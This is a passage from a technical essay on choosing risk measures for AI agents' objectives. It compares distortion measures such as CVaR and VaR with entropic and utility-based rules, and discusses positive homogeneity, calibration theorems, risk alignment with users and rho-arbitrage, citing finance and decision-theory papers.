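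These are good reasons to avoid mean-variance and VaR, but they do not favour distortion measures over the remaining rules. The plain mean gets both examples right, as do expected utility with any increasing, concave utility function and the entropic risk measure, which expresses a particular kind of expected utility as a sum of money. In Majumdar and Pavone's comparison, the entropic risk measure satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance and law invariance, but not positive homogeneity, subadditivity or comonotone additivity. The case for preferring distortion measures to it therefore depends on those last three axioms.

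Majumdar and Pavone have doubts about the last two axioms, which concern diversification. They describe a humanoid robot that has one cost for leaning its torso and another for letting its gaze drift from a target. It cannot do these tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of two deposits would mean. They ask whether designers should drop both axioms for low-level control and keep them for high-level decisions where a robot can spread its risks.

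Comonotone additivity and monotonicity together imply positive homogeneity. Any payoff rises and falls with itself, so comonotone additivity gives ρ(X + X) = 2ρ(X), and monotonicity extends the result to every positive multiple. A designer who accepts both axioms therefore accepts that risk scales with the stakes. A designer who gives up comonotone additivity, as Majumdar and Pavone consider doing, needs a separate reason to keep positive homogeneity. The only reason they offer is that changing the units of the payoff should rescale the risk by the same factor.

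### Refusing small bets

Another argument for distortion objectives starts from a weakness in expected utility. Many people refuse small bets that are slightly in their favour, such as an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110. An expected-utility agent can refuse such a bet only because its utility function is curved, and a curve that bends noticeably over 100 units bends enormously over thousands. Rabin (2000) proved this as a theorem in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. For example, an expected-utility agent that refuses this bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining any amount, however large.

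The proof needs only a concave utility function and some arithmetic. Let D be the utility that the agent would lose if it lost 100. Since it refuses the bet, a gain of 110 is worth at most D. If it already had that 110, it would still refuse, so the next 110 would be worth no more than the last 100 it had received. That last 100 is worth at most 10/11 of the 110 it belongs to, because utility grows more slowly as wealth rises. Each further gain of 110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the one before, and all possible gains together are worth at most

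D × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11D.

Losses grow in the same way. If the agent were 200 poorer, it would still refuse the bet, so losing another 100 would cost it at least as much utility as gaining 110 would add. That 110 is worth at least 1.1D, since the agent would be poorer when it received it. The utility cost of losing 100 therefore rises by at least a tenth for every 200 already lost, and a loss of 1,000 costs at least

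2D × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2D.

No gain can be worth more than 11D, so the agent must refuse.

A distortion agent avoids this result. It refuses to risk 100 for 110 if g(½) is at least 110/210, or about 0.524. If g(½) = 0.53, the agent requires a gain of 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, times the possible loss at every scale. It refuses to risk 100 for 110 but will risk 1,000 for 1,130.

This is a serious problem at catastrophic stakes, because the same agent accepts a gamble with even chances of losing 1,000,000 and gaining 1,130,000. The fixed ratio of gain to loss that keeps it from becoming absurdly timid about losing 1,000 also keeps it from becoming more cautious about losing 1,000,000.

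Rabin's theorem is a problem for a designer only if the agent ought to refuse small favourable bets at every level of wealth, and catastrophe aversion does not require this. Consider an expected-utility agent with constant absolute risk aversion, u(w) = 1 − exp(−aw), where a = ln 2/1,000,000. It refuses any bet with an even chance of losing a million, however large the possible gain, because losing a million would lower its utility by as much as infinite wealth would raise it. But it accepts an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 100.01. It accepts odds of 1.13 to 1 at small stakes and refuses them at large ones, as the stakes test requires.

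A distortion agent's caution about small bets may also disappear once it takes its other risks into account. Under the Wang transform with η = 1, an agent considering an even bet alone requires a gain of 5.3 times the loss. But if its payoff is already normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10,000, adding an independent even bet of −100 or +110 raises the mean by 5 and the standard deviation by only about 0.55. The distorted value rises by about 4.4, so the agent takes the bet. An agent that judges its total payoff would therefore refuse few small bets, and distortion explains such refusals only if the agent considers each bet in isolation.

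Safra and Segal (2008) showed in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments similar to Rabin's apply to theories outside expected utility. However, those arguments need a different premise to count against a distortion agent, because refusing an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 110 at every level of wealth does not by itself commit the agent to absurd choices at large stakes.

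### The same argument turned on probabilities

Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a plausible theory for decision under risk?*, examined what expected utility implies when the payoffs stay fixed and the probabilities change. Suppose an agent can choose between two gambles. The simple gamble pays 30 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The mixed gamble pays 30 with probability p − 0.05, 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The mixed gamble pays 0.5 less on average, but it cuts the chance of getting nothing by five percentage points. If an expected-utility agent prefers the mixed gamble at p = 0.5, it must prefer it at every p, because p cancels out of the comparison.

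We can see what this pattern means for a distortion agent by dividing the cases into twenty equal groups, ranked from worst to best. Switching to the mixed gamble raises the payoff from 0 to 10 in one group and lowers it from 30 to 10 in the next better group. An agent that prefers the switch must give the worse group at least twice the weight of the better one. If it prefers the switch at all nineteen values of p from 0.05 to 0.95, the weights must at least double with every step towards the worst group. The worst ten groups then have at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the best ten. This agent would value a coin flip for 3 million or nothing at less than 3,000.

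Cox and colleagues tested both patterns with real payments. Participants in Atlanta, Magdeburg and Calcutta chose between simple and mixed gambles at nine different probabilities, with prizes such as $40 and $10. Allowing for random mistakes, they estimated that between 56% and 81% of each group preferred the mixed gamble at all nine. A theory that is linear in outcomes would imply that the Calcutta participants, whose prizes were 400 and 80 rupees, prefer 1,000 for certain to a coin flip for a million.

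The experiments supported Rabin's premise nearly as well. In Magdeburg, an estimated 54% of participants refused to add a bet of −100 or +110 to any of six sure amounts between 3,000 and 110,000 euros. A casino gamble decided whether they would receive such sums. In Calcutta, 43% of the students consistently refused a bet of −20 or +30 rupees, and 82% refused a bet of −50 or +90. For them, 50 rupees was a day's pay. These refusals lead to absurd conclusions under expected utility, just as preferring the mixed gambles does under distortion. Rank-dependent utility is vulnerable to both problems. Cox and colleagues suggest that a theory could avoid them by using undistorted probabilities and valuing outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point that shifts with the choice on offer.

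The refusals support linear outcomes less than they seem to. The experimenters varied the sure amount to which they added the bet but kept the size of the bet fixed. The results are therefore evidence for translation invariance, which an agent with constant absolute risk aversion also satisfies. To support linear outcomes, the experimenters would have to show that the same person makes the same choice when they multiply every payoff by ten or a hundred.

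A designer who does not want to imitate people can reject the premises of either calibration argument. But some distortion objectives lead to the absurd conclusion even without those premises. CVaR at α = 0.05 assigns a value of zero to a coin flip between 3 million and nothing, so an agent using it would choose a certain 1 over the flip. The square-root distortion values the same flip at about 880,000. Cox and colleagues' argument is therefore most useful as a warning about combining strong distortion with linear outcomes, and as evidence that no single function g will reproduce how people choose.

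### Matching the user's attitude to risk

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, three linked papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that an agent acting on someone's behalf may need to know that person's attitude to risk as well as their goals. They imagine two diners who agree that one restaurant is more than twice as good as another and that the chance of getting a table at the better one is about even. One diner takes the chance and the other books the worse restaurant. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the probabilities could not tell which option each diner would want.

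How closely an agent should match its user's attitude to risk depends on why people care about risk. If caution is only a means to good results, an agent with a different attitude can serve its user well. If people also care about the risks themselves, a financial adviser who gambles a cautious client's savings lets the client down even if the gamble pays off. On this view the agent should defer to the user, acting as what Clatterbuck and colleagues call a proxy.

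People's choices lend some support to distorting probabilities, because they often conflict with expected utility, most famously in two problems devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a guaranteed 1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second implies the reverse.

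Distortion can explain both choices even if utility is linear in money. Let g(p) be the cube root of p. In the first problem, the certain million is worth 1 million and the gamble 0.92 million. In the second, the 10% chance of 5 million is worth 0.17 million and the 11% chance of a million is worth 0.04 million. The agent therefore takes the certain million in the first problem and the chance of 5 million in the second, as most people do.

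Treating outcomes linearly works less well when the stakes change. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a study by Hans Binswanger, who offered Indian farmers real lotteries, some with prizes larger than a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat cautious, and they became more cautious as the stakes rose. No distortion objective can reproduce that increase in caution. In a test by Holt and Laury, people make ten choices between a safer lottery, which pays 2.00 or 1.60 dollars, and a riskier one, which pays 3.85 or 0.10. The chance of the higher prize rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. An agent that maximises expected payoff takes the safer lottery four times and then switches. An agent with the square-root distortion takes it six times, and would do the same if the prizes were a thousand times larger.

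Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss an alternative that responds to stakes, weighted-linear utility, which Bottomley and Williamson defend. It gives an outcome of x dollars an extra weight that shrinks as x grows, for example 1/(1 + x^¼), and then takes the weighted average. A coin flip for 1 dollar or nothing is then worth a third of the prize, a flip for 10,000 dollars a twelfth, and a flip for 100 million dollars about a hundredth. A distortion agent would value all three flips at the same fraction of the prize. If the aim is to match users, this evidence favours a rule that is nonlinear in outcomes.

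Majumdar and Pavone suggest choosing a distortion measure for a given task by learning which one best explains how people assess risk there. This might work well within a narrow range of stakes, but it would not show how people's caution changes with scale, since every distortion measure is positively homogeneous. The agent would use the g that best fits the ordinary decisions in the data, and would apply the same trade-offs to a disaster that nobody in the data had faced.

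Clatterbuck and colleagues are sceptical of adopting any formal theory of risk as the true account of a user's attitudes. Experiments give conflicting results about which theory fits best, and the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Hypothetical choices between lotteries also poorly predict what people actually do. People's general descriptions of their own attitudes to risk are more reliable but too coarse to determine a function g. Clatterbuck and colleagues instead prefer a menu of agents whose attitudes to risk developers set or constrain, much as pension providers offer conservative, moderate and aggressive portfolios.

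Designers also have a moral reason to limit how closely an agent imitates its user's attitude to risk, because a reckless user's agent can harm other people. An agent that manages an electricity grid takes risks for millions of people who had no say in its design. The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that someone deciding for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule already assumes a strong aversion to risk, since losing the chance of a gain can also harm people.

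## Positive homogeneity: the same verdict at every scale

If a distortion agent accepts a gamble, it also accepts the same gamble with every outcome multiplied by a million. The decision weights depend only on the probabilities and on the order of the outcomes from worst to best, and multiplying the outcomes changes neither. For any positive number λ, therefore,

V(λX) = λV(X),

and V(λX) is above 0 whenever V(X) is. The objection to this property, positive homogeneity, is that large enough stakes ought to change the answer.

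Suppose the payoff is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. An action kills 10 people with probability 0.01 and otherwise saves 3. CVaR at α = 0.05 gives the deaths a weight of 0.2, so the action is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 and the agent takes it. Another action kills a billion people with probability 0.01 and otherwise saves 300 million. It is worth 240 million − 200 million = 40 million, so the agent takes that too.

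An agent that maximises expected payoff would also accept both actions, so the distortion does not cause the problem, but it does not fix it either. The CVaR agent requires better odds, but the same odds at every scale. A stricter measure does not separate the two cases either. At α = 0.02 the loss has a weight of 0.5, so the agent refuses to risk a billion lives to save 300 million, but it also refuses a 1% chance of losing 10 dollars when it would otherwise gain 9.

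An agent that can choose the size of the gamble will prefer high stakes. A gamble worth 0.4 at its original size is worth 4 at ten times the size, so the agent picks the largest version available. If it had to choose between the two actions above, it would choose the one that might kill a billion people.

### Changing the unit and raising the stakes

The axiom V(λX) = λV(X) applies both when the units change and when the amount at stake changes. Majumdar and Pavone defended it as a change of units, and a robot's choices should not depend on whether its designer records repair bills in dollars or in cents. But the axiom treats recording a 100-dollar bill as 10,000 cents the same way as raising the bill to 10,000 dollars, since both multiply the number by a hundred. The first change makes no difference to the robot's owner, while the second might bankrupt him.

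A rule can ignore units and still respond to stakes if one of its parameters has a unit. The entropic risk measure, for example, values a gamble at −(1/a) ln E[exp(−aX)], where a sets the degree of caution. If the payoff counts lives, then a is an amount per life. Let a = 0.001 and consider gambles that kill L people with probability 0.01 and otherwise save 0.3L. The agent accepts if

0.01 exp(aL) + 0.99 exp(−0.3aL) < 1,

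which holds as long as aL is below about 4.3. It therefore accepts the gamble with L = 10 and refuses any version that endangers more than about 4,300 people. If it could choose the size, it would stop at about 2,600. A designer who counts in thousands of lives would set a = 1 per thousand, and the agent would make exactly the same choices.

*Avellaneda-Stoikov and Cartea-Jaimungal as One Framework* (2026), a paper about how market makers set prices, describes the same effect for a trading book. If a trader multiplies every position by λ, her risk becomes λ times what a trader with λ times her risk aversion would assign to the original book. Doubling the book therefore more than doubles its risk.

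The argument from units would establish positive homogeneity if every parameter of the rule had to be a pure number. The parameters of the usual distortion measures are pure numbers: a fraction α of cases, an exponent r or a shift η. None of them is an amount that the agent could compare with a loss, so the rule can be independent of units only by treating all scales alike. Leaving out such an amount saves the designer a difficult decision. If the designer sets the parameter a a thousand times too low, the agent will endanger 4.3 million people instead of 4,300, and nobody can make that mistake with CVaR. But a designer who wants an agent to treat catastrophes differently from dented bumpers has to specify somewhere how large a catastrophe is.

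The axiom also plays a large part in singling out CVaR. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) examines a family of measures, each built from a loss function, that includes both CVaR and the entropic measure. Adding positive homogeneity and a continuity condition called prudence to the family's axioms leaves only CVaR. A designer who doesn't find the argument from units persuasive therefore has less reason to start from CVaR.

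### Sensitivity to large losses

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, turned the objection into a formal property. They call a measure sensitive to losses if every gamble with any chance of a loss has a positive risk, meaning that V is below 0. This is too strict in practice, since a bank that had to be certain of staying solvent would need to charge prohibitive fees. Sensitivity to large losses is a weaker requirement that, for every gamble X with some chance of a loss, there must be a size λ beyond which every larger version of X has a positive risk. An agent with this property can take small risks but will refuse any of them once it is scaled up far enough.

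By their Proposition 3.4, a positively homogeneous measure has the weaker property only if it also has the strict one. Scaling a gamble never changes the sign of V, so an agent that refuses the gamble at an enormous size must also refuse it at the original size. The agent would therefore have to turn down every action with any chance of loss, whatever the gain.

If V(X) is higher than the worst payoff of X, subtracting a sure amount between the two leaves a gamble with some chance of a loss. By translation invariance, the value of this gamble is still above 0, so the agent accepts it at every scale. To avoid this, V(X) must equal the worst payoff for every X. The worst-case measure is therefore the only distortion measure that is sensitive to large losses, and an agent that uses it cannot do ordinary work.

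Herdegen and colleagues found the failure of CVaR more surprising than that of VaR, because banking regulators adopted CVaR for its sensitivity to tail losses. Their counterexample is a gamble that loses 1 with probability p below α and otherwise gains n. The gamble is acceptable under CVaR if n is at least p/(α−p), and it remains acceptable when both amounts are scaled up by the same factor. For p = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.25, which the lives example just clears.

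Herdegen and colleagues also show, in CVaR's favour, that a CVaR agent with α below 1 refuses every gamble with an expected payoff of zero or less, at any size. This is because the average of the worst cases is lower than the average of all cases unless the payoff is constant. The same holds for every concave distortion apart from the plain mean. A CVaR agent also eventually refuses if the loss grows while the gain stays fixed. With a 1% chance of loss and a gain of 3, it refuses once the loss exceeds 12.

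The table shows which of four gambles an agent refuses once someone has multiplied all the outcomes by a large enough number.

| Measure | Loses 1 for certain | Loses 1 with probability 1%, otherwise 0 | Loses 99 with probability 1%, otherwise gains 1 | Loses 10 with probability 1%, otherwise gains 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR, α=0.05 | refuses | does not refuse | does not refuse | does not refuse |
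| Plain mean | refuses | refuses | does not refuse | does not refuse |
| CVaR, α=0.05 | refuses | refuses | refuses | does not refuse |
| Entropic | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Worst case | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

This result gives limited reassurance about catastrophes. An agent that maximises expected payoff already refuses gambles with a negative expected payoff, so the result additionally rules out only those that exactly break even. The dangerous gambles are those with a positive expected payoff, such as the action that might kill a billion people but has an expected payoff of 287 million lives saved.

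Herdegen and colleagues also question whether gains in some outcomes should offset losses in others at all. A bank with a large possible profit can satisfy a CVaR requirement despite a worse risk of default, but its creditors get no direct share of the profit. An artificial agent could also meet the requirement because of possible gains to its owner, even if strangers would suffer the disaster.

### Risk limits that stop working

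A CVaR limit, unlike a CVaR objective, can rule out a gamble and still allow a smaller version of it. But it can do this only if the gamble's measured risk is positive. If the measured risk is zero or negative, it remains so at every scale, and the limit never rules the gamble out.

Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, call a payoff a ρ-arbitrage if its price is zero or less, its measured risk ρ is zero or less, and it has some chance of a gain. An ordinary arbitrage carries no chance of a loss, but a ρ-arbitrage may carry a small chance of an enormous one. They consider a trader who keeps the profits but can lose no more than a job and a reputation, so that beyond some point larger losses hardly matter to him. Suppose he holds a portfolio Y that meets the limit and adds λ copies of a ρ-arbitrage X. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity,

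ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).

As λ increases, the trader's expected gain grows without bound, but neither the measured risk nor the cost rises. Armstrong and Brigo proved that a limit on a coherent risk measure fails to restrain the most reckless trader of this kind exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

Selling insurance shows how a ρ-arbitrage can arise. Suppose a disaster has probability 0.0001 and buyers will pay 0.003 for each unit of cover. The seller's payoff per unit has a CVaR of 0.003 − 0.0001/0.05 = 0.001 at α = 0.05, so its measured risk is negative. The more cover he sells, the lower his measured risk, whether he sells a million units or a trillion. In a market where traders can buy or sell every payoff, a ρ-arbitrage for CVaR exists if and only if some event has a price at least 1/α times its probability, which is twenty times at α = 0.05.

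To see whether real markets offer such opportunities, Armstrong and Brigo collected the bid and ask prices of exchange-traded options on the S&P 500 share index that expired on 22 March 2014, for each day of the week beginning 10 February. They then searched by computer for portfolios that cost nothing and had a negative measured risk, lowering α to find the strictest level at which one still existed. That level ranged from below 0.01% to 0.39% with a model of share prices fitted to past returns, and was below 0.01% on all five days with a model fitted to the option prices. A CVaR limit at the 1% level, five times stricter than the one in the examples above, would have failed to rule out such portfolios on every day under both models.

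The exact levels are uncertain, because two runs of the same simulation for 11 February gave 0.29% and below 0.01%. The result also depends on what the trader can buy. If all assets had normally distributed returns, a limit at the 1% level would fail only if some investment's expected return exceeded the risk-free rate by at least 2.665 standard deviations, which is unrealistic over a year or less. But a trader can combine options into a payoff with frequent small gains and a very rare, very large loss.

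A limit based on a concave utility function avoids this weakness if losses count more than proportionally as they grow. Suppose the risk manager ignores gains and counts a loss of x as x². The gamble that loses 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains 3 has an expected squared loss of 1. Ten copies that fail together have an expected squared loss of 100, and a hundred copies 10,000, so any fixed limit eventually stops the trader from adding more. Armstrong and Brigo proved that in a market with finitely many assets, such a limit fails only if there is a true arbitrage. They also proved that as the trader scales up a ρ-arbitrage that is not a true arbitrage, the risk manager's expected utility falls without bound.

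Much of this carries over to an agent that maximises expected reward within a CVaR budget, even if it cares fully about losses. Herdegen and Khan (2022), in *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage for convex risk measures*, analyse an investor who maximises expected return under a limit on measured risk. If a ρ-arbitrage with a positive expected return exists, the investor has no best portfolio, because a larger one always has a higher expected return and still meets the limit. A regulator cannot rule this out in advance with any positively homogeneous, translation-invariant measure except the worst-case measure.

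A budget of this kind can even encourage an agent to take more risk. At α = 0.05, an agent with a budget of 100,000 refuses a 1% chance of losing 1,000,000 for a gain of 20,000, because the measured risk is 184,000. Suppose it can add a second gamble that loses 2,100,000 in the same cases as the first and otherwise gains 630,000. Together the gambles lose 3,100,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gain 650,000, so their measured risk is 0.2 × 3,100,000 − 0.8 × 650,000 = 100,000, exactly the budget. The agent may therefore take the gamble it refused, provided that it also takes one more than twice as large. Herdegen and Khan describe this danger with a borrowed phrase, "undetected accumulation of risk".

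The theorems assume that the trader can buy any quantity at the same price, and few agents can. A delivery robot cannot make its route a million times longer. An agent that trades with borrowed money, or writes software for millions of machines, comes closer to meeting this assumption. If something limits the size of an agent's gambles, its possible gains and losses are finite, and the theorems do not apply in their strict form. But then the environment limits the damage, and the CVaR budget adds no protection against a gamble with a negative measured risk.

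Checking the limit more often helps in some markets. In *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators*, Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020) consider a risk manager who continuously checks how much a trader's current holdings might lose over a short period ahead. If the trader can buy only the underlying asset, this caps the position unless the asset's expected excess return is extremely high relative to its volatility. At α = 0.05 and low interest rates, the critical ratio of annual return to annual volatility under their formula is about 2 for a one-year period and about 33 for a one-day period. But a trader with access to options can keep replacing one bet on a rare disaster with another, pass every check and still take unlimited risk. An agent could do the same if single actions carried rare and disastrous outcomes.

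### Harm that grows faster than deployment

Finance had its own reason to doubt positive homogeneity from the start. Artzner and colleagues accepted that doubling a position at least doubles its risk, because large holdings are harder to sell. Subadditivity implies that doubling a position at most doubles its risk, so together they require the risk to double exactly. *Star-shaped Risk Measures* (Castagnoli, Cattelan and colleagues, 2021) recounts this history and points out that subadditivity cancels the extra risk that large holdings were supposed to carry.

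In 2002 the mathematicians Hans Föllmer and Alexander Schied replaced positive homogeneity and subadditivity with convexity, which requires only that the risk of a mixture of two positions is no more than the same mixture of their risks. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (Brehmer, 2017) explains their reasoning that a position may grow so large that its owner cannot find enough buyers, and its risk then grows faster than its size. Since X is an equal mixture of 2X and nothing, convexity implies that the risk of 2X is at least twice the risk of X, and it may be much more.

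Acerbi and Scandolo objected that this effect belongs in the valuation of a holding, not in the risk measure. If a large holding is hard to sell, it is worth less than its market price suggests, so the owner should correct its value and then apply a coherent measure. Lacker (2015) defends the convex approach in *Liquidity, Risk Measures, and Concentration of Measure* and answers one part of their criticism, the claim that a convex measure could never reproduce a coherent one when liquidity stopped mattering. The risk per unit of a very small position, the limit of ρ(λX)/λ as λ approaches 0, is always given by a coherent measure. For the entropic measure this limit is the expected loss, while the risk per unit at very large scales approaches the worst case.

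Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve, apply similar reasoning to fleets of AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). They drop positive homogeneity but keep convexity, because the risk of a deployment grows faster than its size once human reviewers cannot keep up and the agents' "blast radii" overlap. An agent's blast radius is the set of records, accounts and systems its actions can reach.

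Overloaded reviewers could make harm grow much faster than the size of the fleet. Suppose reviewers can check 100 suspicious actions a day and block 90% of the harmful ones they check. If a fleet produces 100 suspicious actions a day, 10% of the harmful ones get through. If a fleet ten times larger produces 1,000, the reviewers can check only a tenth of them. They then block 9% of the harmful ones and 91% get through, so the harm is 91 times greater.

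Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, which use invented parameters, illustrate parts of this argument. Each extra unit of review capacity cut the tail loss by 4,056 dollars at first but by only 589 near saturation. In a separate comparison, 256 agents built on the same model needed protection worth 782 dollars each, against 153 for independent agents. But a single agent needed 2,245, so total risk grew more slowly than the fleet in this comparison. The claim that risk eventually grows faster than the fleet depends on the reasoning about reviewers and overlap, which is plausible but not tested by that comparison.

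Acerbi and Scandolo's objection applies here too. In the reviewer example, multiplying the fleet by 10 multiplies the harm by 91, so CVaR applied to the actual harm also rises 91-fold. The designer can keep the axiom as long as they do not estimate the large fleet's harm by multiplying the small fleet's by 10. The liquidity and fleet arguments are therefore reasons to measure harm properly. They do not address the example of a billion lives, where the death counts are already correct and the dispute is whether the agent should accept the same odds.

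Correlated failures within a fleet are another reason to want positive homogeneity. Suppose 1,000 entropic agents with a = 0.001 per life are each offered a gamble that kills 10 people with probability 0.01 and otherwise saves 3. If a shared fault makes all the gambles fail together, the fleet faces a 0.01 probability of killing 10,000 people and otherwise saves 3,000. A single agent with the same a would refuse this combined gamble, but each agent judges only its own part and accepts. Agents using CVaR would reach the same verdict on the parts and the whole, because the CVaRs of gambles that fail together add.

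People can exploit a rule that is more lenient on the parts of a risk than on the whole. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades between dealers, need to raise their safety deposits faster than the size of a position, and Castagnoli and colleagues describe how dealers can respond by splitting a position between several clearing houses. A rule that gets stricter as stakes rise therefore has to cover everything that could go wrong together, including the actions of other copies of the agent. Armstrong and Brigo accept a version of this consequence for banks, arguing that larger institutions should face stricter limits even though positive homogeneity seems to treat large and small ones fairly.

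### Bounded stakes and curved costs

One reply is that positive homogeneity is harmless if the agent can never do much damage. A designer might restrict the agent to small transactions, or make it ask permission before any action that could cause a loss above a fixed amount. The agent would still demand the same odds at every scale within those limits, but that may not matter if the largest possible loss is a broken window. This is a good reason to use CVaR for a warehouse robot but a weak one for an agent with broad powers, because the restrictions are what protect against catastrophe, and they would also do so if the agent maximised its average payoff.

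The bound has to apply to the damage itself. If the designer instead caps the recorded loss, so that every disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the agent is like the trader who can lose only his job. A CVaR agent with α = 0.05 would then accept a 1% chance of any disaster, however large, for a gain of just over 250.

Curving the cost function is a more general solution. Suppose a loss of L lives counts as L + L²/1,000, while gains count in full. With the same 1% risk and a gain of 0.3L, the CVaR agent accepts if 0.24L exceeds 0.2(L + L²/1,000), which holds only when L is below 200. It therefore accepts the gamble when 10 lives are at risk but refuses it when a billion are. V is still positively homogeneous in the adjusted costs, but those costs are no longer proportional to the number of lives lost.

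This answers the objection, but the agent no longer treats outcomes linearly, as a distortion objective does by definition. It now follows a form of rank-dependent utility. Its designer also had to choose the figure of 1,000 lives, and the argument from units seemed to make that kind of judgement about size unnecessary.

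## Which outcome sizes count, and how much

Positive homogeneity concerns what happens when every outcome of a gamble is scaled up by the same factor, which is separate from how the outcomes within one gamble count against each other. A distortion objective may give some outcomes no weight. The rest count in proportion to their size, and a large enough gain can make up for a loss of any size.

### Outcomes with no weight

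CVaR at α = 0.05 gives no weight to the best 95% of cases. Suppose two plans each lose 100 in 5% of cases, and in the remaining 95% one breaks even while the other gains 10,000. Both have a CVaR of −100, so an agent that maximizes CVaR might choose either.

The indifference is more worrying when the bad outcome is a catastrophe. Suppose one plan has a 10% chance of losing 1,000,000 and another has a 9% chance. The worst 5% of outcomes are all catastrophic under both plans, so each has a CVaR of −1,000,000 and the agent fails the responsiveness test. It would give up nothing to cut the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 6%.

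Mixing in a little of the mean breaks such ties. With 90% of the weight on CVaR and 10% on the mean, the agent would pay up to 1,000 to cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, while an agent that maximises expected payoff would pay up to 10,000. Decision weights add up to 1, so putting extra weight on the rarest disasters leaves less for other outcomes. Every concave g other than the plain mean therefore makes an agent less willing than a risk-neutral one to pay to reduce the chance of a catastrophe once that chance is high enough.

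VaR gives no weight to losses beyond its quantile. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a limit on VaR is the same as a chance constraint, which caps the probability that a robot's cost exceeds some threshold. Such a limit works for events that either happen or don't, such as hitting an obstacle, but not when some crashes are much worse than others.

One way to repair VaR is to accept a gamble only if, for every size of loss, the chance of losing more than that stays below a limit set for that size. Herdegen and colleagues prove that this rule is sensitive to large losses exactly when the limit falls to zero as the loss grows. The Dutch criterion line has this form, since it limits the frequency of n or more deaths to 0.001/n² a year. The repaired rule gives up positive homogeneity, and Evans and Verlander's objections to criterion lines also apply to it.

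### Counting losses in proportion to their size

Momal illustrates the trouble with averages by comparing a 10% chance that a one-gram grain of sand falls on your head with a 1-in-10,000 chance that a one-kilogram stone does. The expected weight is 0.1 grams either way. CVaR at α = 0.05 separates them, scoring the sand as 1 gram and the stone as 2. But it also scores a 1% chance of a ten-gram pebble as 2 grams, so an agent that used it and measured harm by weight would be indifferent between the pebble and the stone.

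This happens because CVaR takes a plain average of outcomes inside the tail. If an action loses L with a probability p below α and otherwise breaks even, its value is −pL/α. A CVaR agent therefore ranks such actions by expected loss, as a risk-neutral agent would. It passes the spread test as set earlier, because it values a certain loss of 100 at −100 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 1,000,000 at −2,000. But it also values a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 at −2,000, so it is indifferent between the two gambles. The agent does not avoid spread among losses with probabilities below α, where most catastrophes lie.

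The square-root distortion does not have this limit. It values a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 100,000 at about −3,160 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a million at −10,000. But it also counts outcomes linearly when their weights are equal. If an agent's payoff is minus the number of deaths on an island of 100,000 people, it treats a disaster that kills everyone as exactly twice as bad as an equally likely one that kills half. The 50,000 survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild, whereas the larger one ends the island's language and institutions and removes every later generation.

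As with Sunstein's comparison, a designer can include the extra harm in the payoff. But if the payoff counts only deaths, a distortion objective cannot correct the omission, because no choice of the distortion function g changes the ratio between two losses with the same weight.

### Gains that offset losses

With a 1% chance of loss and α = 0.05, the gain has a weight of 0.8 in the tail average, so a large enough gain outweighs any loss. Suppose two actions each have a 1% chance of losing 1,000, but the first otherwise gains 100 and the second otherwise gains 300. The agent refuses the first, which has a CVaR of −120, and accepts the second, which has a CVaR of +40. Anyone who bears only the losses is equally exposed to both.

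Herdegen and colleagues raised this doubt about banks, whose creditors have no direct share in the profits. *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions* (Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari, 2014) defines a test as surplus invariant if its result depends only on losses. Under such a test, two banks with the same shortfall in every scenario both pass or both fail, however much their profits differ. A CVaR test is not surplus invariant, but a VaR test is, because it depends only on how likely the bank is to fall short.

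They also proved that any closed, coherent, law-invariant and surplus-invariant test must reject every position with any chance of a loss. Suppose the test accepts a gamble with a 1% chance of losing 1. Since gains don't matter, it also accepts that gamble with the gains removed. Since only the distribution matters, it accepts a loss of 1 in any 1% of cases. Now divide the cases into a hundred equally likely groups, and for each group take the gamble that loses 1 only in that group. A coherent test must accept the sum of these gambles, which is a certain loss of 1, and by positive homogeneity it must accept a certain loss of any size. A test that accepts everything is useless, so the test must reject any chance of loss.

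The same reasoning applies to an agent that compares each action with doing nothing. Under a concave distortion objective, it can accept a risk only because gains offset losses. Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, conclude that CVaR-based regulation does not necessarily protect a bank's creditors much better than VaR-based regulation. They call for caution in using CVaR to set capital requirements and control portfolio risk, but they do not reject it.

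If gains should not offset losses, a designer can measure the losses alone. Koch-Medina, Munari and Šikić (2015), in *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage*, describe two such limits:

- Expected tail loss: set every gain to zero, then require that the CVaR of what remains is no worse than a budget.
- Shortfall risk: cap the expected value of a convex function of the losses, such as the squared loss in the earlier example of a risk manager.

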